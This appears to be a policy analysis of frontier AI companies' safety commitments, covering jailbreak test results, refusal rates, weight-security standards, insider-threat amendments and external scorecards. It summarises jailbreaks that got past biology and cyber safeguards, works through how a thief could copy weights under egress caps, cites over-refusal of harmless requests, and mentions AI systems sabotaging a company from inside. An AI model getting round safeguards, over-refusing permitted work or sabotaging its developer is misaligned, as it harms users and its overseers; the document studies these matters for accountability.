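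OpenAI's record since then is mixed. It first applied its High level for biology in July 2025, and by May 2026 it was applying it to a model in its Instant line as well, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The company's own tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measure how its models handle difficult biology requests without help from separate monitors:

| Model | Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
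|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |

The share of unsafe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 3.9% for GPT-5.4 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while wrongful refusals almost disappeared. That may be a good trade if the monitors catch the unsafe responses.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI gave a limited group access to the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and responded correctly to 99% of safe ones. The best models on the same test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio may draw the line around dangerous biology differently from OpenAI, and OpenAI may have changed the safeguards before the wider launch. The test measured refusals rather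 than resistance to jailbreaks, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak when the model already answers the question. OpenAI had applied its High level to this model and called the safeguards its most robust yet, so reaching a threshold evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's safeguards will match the best of its competitors'.

Refusal rates can also overstate protection. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists and so has reason to dislike unnecessary refusals, tested models on routine laboratory work and on risky tasks written to avoid obvious warning words. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that models which refused more of the risky tasks also refused more of the routine ones (a correlation of 0.91). LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* adds that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine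 work more often. Some of what looks like strong protection may therefore be a reaction to alarming words.

Cisco, which sells security products, got past the biology safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. AISI needed five to seven hours, but it was looking for a jailbreak that works across the whole subject, which is much harder than getting some information about biological weapons. The Next Web also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak, so a safeguard can be too strict for legitimate researchers and still too weak to stop a jailbreak.

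Testers also don't get the same access at every company, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable. AISI has worked closely with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements. Testers who know more about a system should break it faster, so the companies that cooperate most may look worse than they are, while a company that admits no testers has no bad results to publish.

### Models that anyone can download

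Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so any user can remove the safeguards as easily as a thief could remove them from a stolen copy. The developer can't patch a copy once someone has downloaded it. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo the protection.

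Open-weight models also limit what a company can achieve by promising to safeguard its closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest guardrails in a handful of highly capable closed models, but warned that these guardrails offer little practical security if an equally capable open model provides the same help. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If nobody can keep safeguards on the open models, even perfect safeguards on the best closed model would delay attackers by only about that long. That delay can still be valuable, for example if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software.

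### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework has thresholds for cyberattacks as well as for biology. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* confirms that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

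For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

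Six hours is about as long as AISI needed to jailbreak biology safeguards in 2025, and far longer than the 10 minutes it needed for safeguards against other harms. So cyber safeguards may now be roughly as strong as the better biology safeguards were a year earlier. The models and attack techniques have changed too much for a firmer conclusion.

Anthropic is stronger evidence against the need for a formal threshold, because its RSP has none for cyberattacks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards. It also set the safeguards to block many more harmless requests than in any previous launch. Its stated reasons were both protective and commercial, since strict cyber safeguards let it offer the model's other abilities widely.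 Anthropic could probably move so fast partly because it had already learned to build and run such safeguards for ASL-3, in which case the RSP deserves some indirect credit.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for three weeks

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government placed export controls on both, barring foreign nationals from accessing them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

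Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, confirms that the Department of Commerce issued the order, but the explanation of the government's motives is Anthropic's.

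Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, though it has an interest in making it look that way. It says that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anyone with the Amazon report can check that claim. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong.

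Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The company withdrew a model and strengthened its safeguards within three weeks, but it did so under a legal order, so this isn't an example of a voluntary commitment forcing a company to stop.

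### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how bad a jailbreak has to be before anyone should act. Anthropic responded by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. As Anthropic describes the draft, assessors add up scores for four things:

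- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

Assessors can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner can detect it. If Anthropic is right about what other models can do, the Amazon bypass would also score at or near zero.

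Outside tests would be easier to compare if they rated jailbreaks on a shared scale instead of by hours of expert effort, because the scale takes account of what the attacker gains. But it also rates a jailbreak as less serious when other companies' models already give the same help. That is reasonable for estimating how much extra harm one jailbreak could do. It would be a risky basis for a safety commitment, though, because each company's obligations would shrink as its competitors' safeguards got worse.

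## Information security: a mixed record

The ASL-3 Security Standard is the half of ASL-3 meant to prevent theft of model weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls jailbreak resistance a partial success but describes the policy's effect on information security as a "mixed success/failure story".

Outsiders have much less evidence about security than about jailbreaks. Anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot and time how long it takes, but breaking into a company's servers without permission is a crime, and publishing its defences in detail would help attackers. The record is therefore mostly the standard, Anthropic's descriptions of what it built, some incidents, and arguments about what the standard meant.

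### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines its five security levels as follows.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those institutions |

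RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand an attack by roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, while SL5 is meant to withstand a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND's researchers concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. The team that wrote the RAND report advised Anthropic on its first list of security measures, but Anthropic wrote its own definition of ASL-3 and has changed it several times.

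### What the standard asked for

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and ensure that advanced attackers such as states could not steal them "without significant expense". An appendix listed specific measures, such as having staff work with the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, requiring more than one person for sensitive actions, and having a dedicated team keep attacking the company's own systems. Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list after RAND's report came out.

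Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced the specific measures with a general result. The wording, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) kept, was that the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It had to meet four criteria:

1. Identify who might try to steal the weights and how, and keep this analysis up to date.
2. Follow recognised security frameworks for controlling access, securing suppliers' software and hardware, monitoring systems and staffing the work.
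3. Plan audits, including independent tests by expert attackers.
4. Document how models hosted by partner companies would meet the same criteria.

Anthropic said that a less prescriptive standard would let it adapt as its understanding improved, and that the new version clarified which attackers were in scope. But the new version also promised less protection against states. The first version required theft to be expensive for them, while the new one covered only state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods and excluded those that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic argued that a model at this level shouldn't make the excluded programmes meaningfully more dangerous, which is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists.

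### What Anthropic built

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of more than 100 new controls. One automates two-party control, under which an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also stopped company devices from running unapproved software, and added reviews and cryptographic signatures for changes to sensitive code.

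Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, including people in "security-adjacent roles". That is just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. This is a substantial commitment of resources, but without an earlier figure for comparison, outsiders can't tell how many of those people Anthropic added because of the policy.

Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the controls, and Anthropic says they made important suggestions. It did not name the auditors or publish their findings.

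### Slowing a thief down

The control that received the most attention was a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave a computer system. Model weights are far larger than the text a model sends to users, so a company can cap outgoing data tightly enough that copying the weights out would take a long time, and somebody should notice, while the model keeps answering users.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and its servers can send out 1.25 gigabytes a second. A thief using the whole connection could copy the weights in about 27 minutes. If the company capped outgoing data at 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days.

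The thief could cut this time to under six days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, though that would probably reduce the model's quality. Legitimate traffic is a bigger problem. If the servers normally send customers 100 megabytes a second, the company can't set the cap any lower without cutting customers off. A thief who takes only 1% of that flow still finishes in 23 days and is much harder to spot. The method therefore works best on systems that have little reason to send data out, and it works only if somebody investigates unusual traffic.

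A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of a building on a storage device. It helps at a partner's data centre only if the partner applies one too.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". It expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, so it hadn't reached that point when it declared that it met the standard. It said the work had already helped as "a forcing function to understand and control" how data left its systems. Engineers need to know which flows of data are legitimate before they can choose a sensible cap. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation in case it eventually had to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

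### The amendment of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's protections against insiders. It had previously promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a state, willingly or under pressure. After the change, it promised protection only against "basic" insiders.

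Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has such access or can request it temporarily. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. Even a junior engineer counts as sophisticated if their job involves those systems.

| Possible thief | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 (2024–25) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) |
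|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist group | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| State targeting Anthropic specifically | Theft must be expensive | Excluded | Excluded |
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | General insider controls | Covered | Covered |
| Employee with such access, acting alone | General insider controls | Covered as part of "most insider risk" | Excluded |
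| Insider working for a state | General insider controls | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The most important change is in the fourth row. In March 2025 Anthropic's promise still applied, at least on a natural reading, to a researcher with access to the weights who decides to sell a copy to a criminal gang, but by late May it did not.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the amendment. The first was that the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The second was that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they don't add much risk. The third concerned the other threshold that required ASL-3 security, which is reached when a model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was that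 AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing the weights.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone the unguarded model. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it can't take back posted weights. In its activation report that same month, Anthropic explained that stolen weights could enable the persistent, unguarded access central to its concerns.

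The second reason is better if the group of insiders is small, but Anthropic didn't say how many people it contained. A criminal gang can also bribe an employee or take over their account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from copying the weights will find it harder to stop the gang too, although two-party control should help against a hijacked account because the thief would still need a second person's approval.

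Critics also objected that Anthropic had relaxed the standard about a week before announcing that it complied, which made it look as though the company had fitted the standard to the security it already had. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made the broader charge that Anthropic had released a model it classified as risky "without meeting requirements it previously promised".

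Karnofsky's later account gives the critics some support. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people believed ASL-3 was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thinks meeting that standard would have been unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. If he is right, holding to the stricter reading would have forced the company to find a stopgap, delay the model or admit that it had fallen short.

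Anthropic followed its own rules for changing the policy, which required the board's approval and a public record of the change. Its reasons for the amendment could be sincere. But a forcing function is supposed to make a company do more work when it is about to miss a goal, and Anthropic instead lowered the goal, at least as some people had understood it.

### Do cloud companies count as insiders?

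The amendment became more controversial in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its promise. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he argues as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights must be in many of those companies' data centres.
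3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. They could, for instance, alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine they controlled.
4. It is extremely difficult to protect data on a machine from someone with that much access.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against espionage teams at the companies that host its models.

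Habryka objected that the arrangement seemed incompatible with what Anthropic had written, though he didn't consider it especially reckless. He considered whether the cloud companies might fall under the exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. He rejected this because the theft wouldn't need the novel attack methods the exception describes, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would probably have to include many others.

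Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

Karnofsky agreed that the amendment put this threat out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people with authorised access at partner companies, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that he thought supported him. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. His main concern was individual terrorists and small groups, so he thought stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough.

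Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He had assumed the amendment excluded perhaps 50 to 100 people, but he thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is a much larger category. A data centre technician, for example, might be able to reach such a machine without permission to open the files on it. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and said he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

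I think Habryka's reading is better. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and covered partner companies in a separate criterion. Commenters who searched RAND's report also found that "insider" almost always meant an employee, although one passage could be read to include others.

Karnofsky has the better argument about the size of the danger. Even Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. An executive who ordered one would risk prison and enormous damage to the company, and a cloud provider is unlikely to help a novice build a biological weapon.

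Whether Anthropic broke its promise remains unresolved. Habryka accepted that Anthropic would be complying if its partners couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's support. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including access approvals, audit logs and protections against their own insiders, but outsiders can't tell how well these would work against a determined executive. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

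The dispute shows that even a detailed policy can leave unclear what it covers. A deputy security chief, an adviser on the policy and an informed critic all read the same two sentences and disagreed about whether the promise covered three of the world's largest technology companies.

### A goal that was either too easy or out of reach

Karnofsky believes the RSP "galvanized a concerted effort" on security across Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits it with leading the company to build up its security capacity more aggressively, concentrate more on protecting the weights, and put much more work into egress controls. He considers the first effect good and the other two mixed.

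His main worry is that Anthropic underinvested in ordinary security, the many small, "unsexy" improvements that help against all sorts of attackers, because it was concentrating on a few prominent measures. Similarly, students in the proofreading experiment who had a goal for one kind of error were less likely to correct the other. Anthropic has since given ordinary security more attention in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

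Karnofsky also thinks people disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop employees with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic. If it wasn't required, he believes Anthropic "probably" meets the standard even without egress controls. Neither reading satisfies his own rule that a goal should be both ambitious and achievable. In the terms of the worked example, the stricter reading calls for a safeguard that would have been years late, and the looser reading calls for one that was almost ready.

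Yet Anthropic did a good deal of security work, which neither reading explains well. Perhaps, because of the confusion, some staff believed in the stricter goal and kept working towards it even though the company could satisfy the easier one. Anthropic may also have wanted better security for commercial reasons, since its weights are among its most valuable assets and a competitor who stole them would save enormous development costs. This makes security a worse test of the RSP than bioweapons classifiers, which annoy some customers and earn little directly.

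Karnofsky's account favours the rewrite he led, since it makes the old standard look like a distraction. But he also blames himself for emphasising weight security in the past, and he still considers egress controls "a pretty good bet". He has become more pessimistic about stopping the strongest attackers, whom ASL-4 was generally expected to cover.

### Leaks that didn't involve weights

Several incidents in 2026 fit his worry about ordinary security, although none of them exposed model weights.

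The most serious incident was the contractors' use of Mythos Preview that spring with an access key they weren't meant to have. They used the model on Anthropic's own systems, which didn't require copying the weights, so the company could cut off their access quickly once it found out. It couldn't have done that if they had stolen the weights.

A standard for preventing weight theft didn't cover this. The misuse half of ASL-3 was more relevant, because it required alternative controls for anyone who used a model with reduced safeguards. The first version of the security standard would also have helped a little, because it limited how many times each set of login credentials could be used to query a model. Anthropic left that limit out of later versions. It wouldn't have stopped the contractors from getting the key, but it could have restricted what they did with it.

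Anthropic confirmed two other leaks in March 2026 and attributed both to human error. In one, a misconfigured publishing system left unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, where the public could find them. In the other, a packaging mistake in a software update exposed the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

The ASL-3 Security Standard didn't cover the draft announcement, which revealed Anthropic's plans but didn't help anyone run the model. Claude Code's source code is a slightly less clear case, because the first version of the policy had the heading "Model weight and code security", while later versions focused on weights. But Claude Code is a program that customers install on their own computers, and its source code doesn't contain the model, so Anthropic probably hadn't promised to protect it even under the older wording.

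All three incidents were failures of routine work, such as fixing flaws, checking settings and reviewing what goes into an update. The eleven-month gap in the biology filters also came from a single wrong setting. A company could meet a strict standard on weight theft and still make all of these mistakes. The incidents don't show that the weight-security measures failed, because nobody had to get past them. They also don't prove that the measures caused the neglect of routine work, since companies without such a policy misconfigure their systems too.

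### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Google DeepMind ties its security goals to RAND's scale. Its 2025 framework recommends about SL2 for models that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. The recommendation on weapons is less demanding than ASL-3, which covers organised cybercrime groups even after the amendment. But Google DeepMind's goals are easier to compare with an outside benchmark and harder to loosen by redefining a word. Because some of its measures would achieve much less if other developers didn't adopt them, the company presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, which makes them weaker as unilateral commitments.

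OpenAI requires stronger security controls once a model reaches its High capability threshold. Its 2025 framework lists categories of controls, such as access management, supply chain security and auditing, but doesn't name a RAND level. OpenAI has said that it protects the weights of models at this level with access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring and egress controls, which limit outgoing data. Since Anthropic isn't the only company to limit outgoing data, it might eventually have done so without the RSP. But OpenAI was also acting under a framework with capability thresholds, so its example doesn't show what a company would do without one.

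None of this shows how hard it would be to steal any of the three companies' weights. Each company decides for itself whether its security is good enough, and none can publish all the details safely. An auditor with confidential access could test the defences and publish a conclusion without revealing how they work.

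## Audits of whether companies keep their commitments

Several outside groups have checked AI companies' promises by scoring many companies against the same list of questions. They rely mostly on what the companies publish, so they can find out what each company has put in writing and whether it can document keeping its promises. It is much harder to tell whether a promise changed what the company did.

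### The White House pledges

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight joint pledges to the White House about testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the sixteen companies could show that it had kept the pledges.

They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

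The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges were closer to what the early signatories already did. Selection bias also complicates studies of chemical companies, but here the firms with better records seem to have joined first.

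Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, because it gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another.) Scores were low partly because companies never promised to publish their security practices, and describing them in detail could help attackers. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, because at least one company earned each of the security points without disclosing anything dangerous.

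Anthropic, for example, did not get the point for limiting access to model weights. Its May 2025 description of two-party control would probably have earned that point, regardless of when the company introduced the control. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make audio or image generators got the points automatically.

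This study is only indirect evidence about if-then commitments, because the pledges were joint and none of them required stronger safeguards once a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Its scores therefore can't show whether thresholds make companies finish safeguards in time. The study is more useful as a warning about vague wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

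### What companies promise in their own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements and quotes the relevant passages. All twelve include safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. METR records whether an element is present but doesn't grade it.

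In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on how specific and firm their promises were. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, and drew their 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Companies could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and they scored lower for writing "we may" than for writing "we will".

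Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are very low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding standard that other industries took decades to develop. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic has an executive in charge of its policy, OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can review management's decisions, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits, but no company has all three. Since at least one company has already made each of these commitments, the others can't easily argue that making them is impossible.

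A company that makes strong commitments may not keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier. A company whose models are far from a threshold can promise a lot without giving up much. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place overall deserves some caution.

The two comparisons can give very different impressions of the same framework. METR counts xAI among the companies whose frameworks include safeguards for released models, while Stelling and colleagues give xAI a score of 5% for its plans to reduce risks.

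### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both revisions weakened some promises without a clear explanation.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outsiders will red-team the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside red teams unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
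| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | One threshold concerns AI progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" does |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for what competitors do | A release may be justified if it adds little risk beyond competitors' models |

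Google DeepMind's revision was partly a retreat, but it also extended the framework to manipulation and misaligned AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may loosen a promise because it has learned the promise was badly designed, or may simplify a document without changing its practice. But without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell learning from backsliding. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, it published long explanations. These gave critics specific reasons to dispute, but they don't show that the decision was right.

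Stelling and colleagues also warn that a framework can't show what a company does in practice. A company with excellent unpublished procedures would score badly, and one that ignored its own policy could score well. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. A company also gets credit under their criteria for having a threshold, even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

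### Grades for the companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' written promises. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year and openly aims to put companies under reputational pressure, which forcing functions may depend on.

For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence included public documents, test results and companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct a grade even though they can inspect the evidence.

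| Company | White House pledges | Written framework (SaferAI) | Index: frameworks | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | D | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure, but their grades are unimpressive. The experts criticised the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, so a company can rank first in this index even if it has weakened or dropped an important promise.

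So far, little evidence suggests that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has pushed companies to improve. On its scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.64 in the 2025 edition to 2.66 a year later. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gained between 0.18 and 0.26 points, but xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, so small gains may not reflect real improvements.

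### Did one company's promise pull others along?

Supporters of unilateral commitments often argue that competitors will copy them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and at least twelve companies now have one, which fits that argument, but the timing suggests that copying is not the only explanation.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more have signed since. Of the original sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the same comparison. So two of Anthropic's closest competitors followed its example in the eight months when that example was the main influence.

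The other nine companies published after governments had asked for frameworks. Over half of the twelve announced theirs in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). All twelve signed the Seoul pledge, while Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed it nor published a framework. This suggests that the joint pledge explains much of the spread of frameworks, though two Chinese companies are a poor comparison group because they face different regulation and public pressure.

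Even under the joint pledge, only nine of the 17 signatories that had no framework at the time of the summit published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, names six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic may still deserve indirect credit. The Seoul pledge covered roughly what the three existing policies already contained, and governments can more easily request something when a company has shown that it can be done. This was one of the original aims Karnofsky described. Nobody knows whether governments would have obtained the same pledge without Anthropic's example.

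Companies may now also publish safety frameworks because of the law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A new framework is therefore weak evidence that one company is copying another.

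### Copying the document or the safeguard

A company can copy another's safety framework in a few weeks, but a classifier guard takes engineers, computing power and a willingness to annoy some customers. Safety depends on whether other companies adopt the guard, not just the framework.

Only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Bengio and colleagues name the same three as adding precautionary safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. Companies that committed early may have been readier to act, but these three also had some of the most capable models, and so more reason to worry. They may have acted at about the same time because their models had reached similar abilities, rather than because they copied one another.

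The thresholds in most of the nine later adopters' frameworks may not have become relevant yet. The frameworks could prove useful when they do, but so far they are mostly evidence that more companies have adopted such documents. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, which also suggests that safeguards have spread less than frameworks have.

Some of the document's more demanding parts haven't spread to other companies. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that described in detail a role like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and eight of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion. Karnofsky thinks this role was central to getting Anthropic's jailbreak defences built, so competitors may have copied the thresholds without the role that made people work towards them.

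Imitation can also lower standards. Google DeepMind compares some risks with those from models that are already widely available, and Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under rules like these, one company's carelessness can allow others to weaken their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalise careful companies while careless ones carry on.

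### What scorecards miss

All of these assessments reward disclosure to some degree, so a company can often raise its score by writing a better document. SaferAI's study ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes risks and monitoring in more detail. The index ranks Google DeepMind higher, but both rankings could be right, since the index also considers research, testing and conduct.

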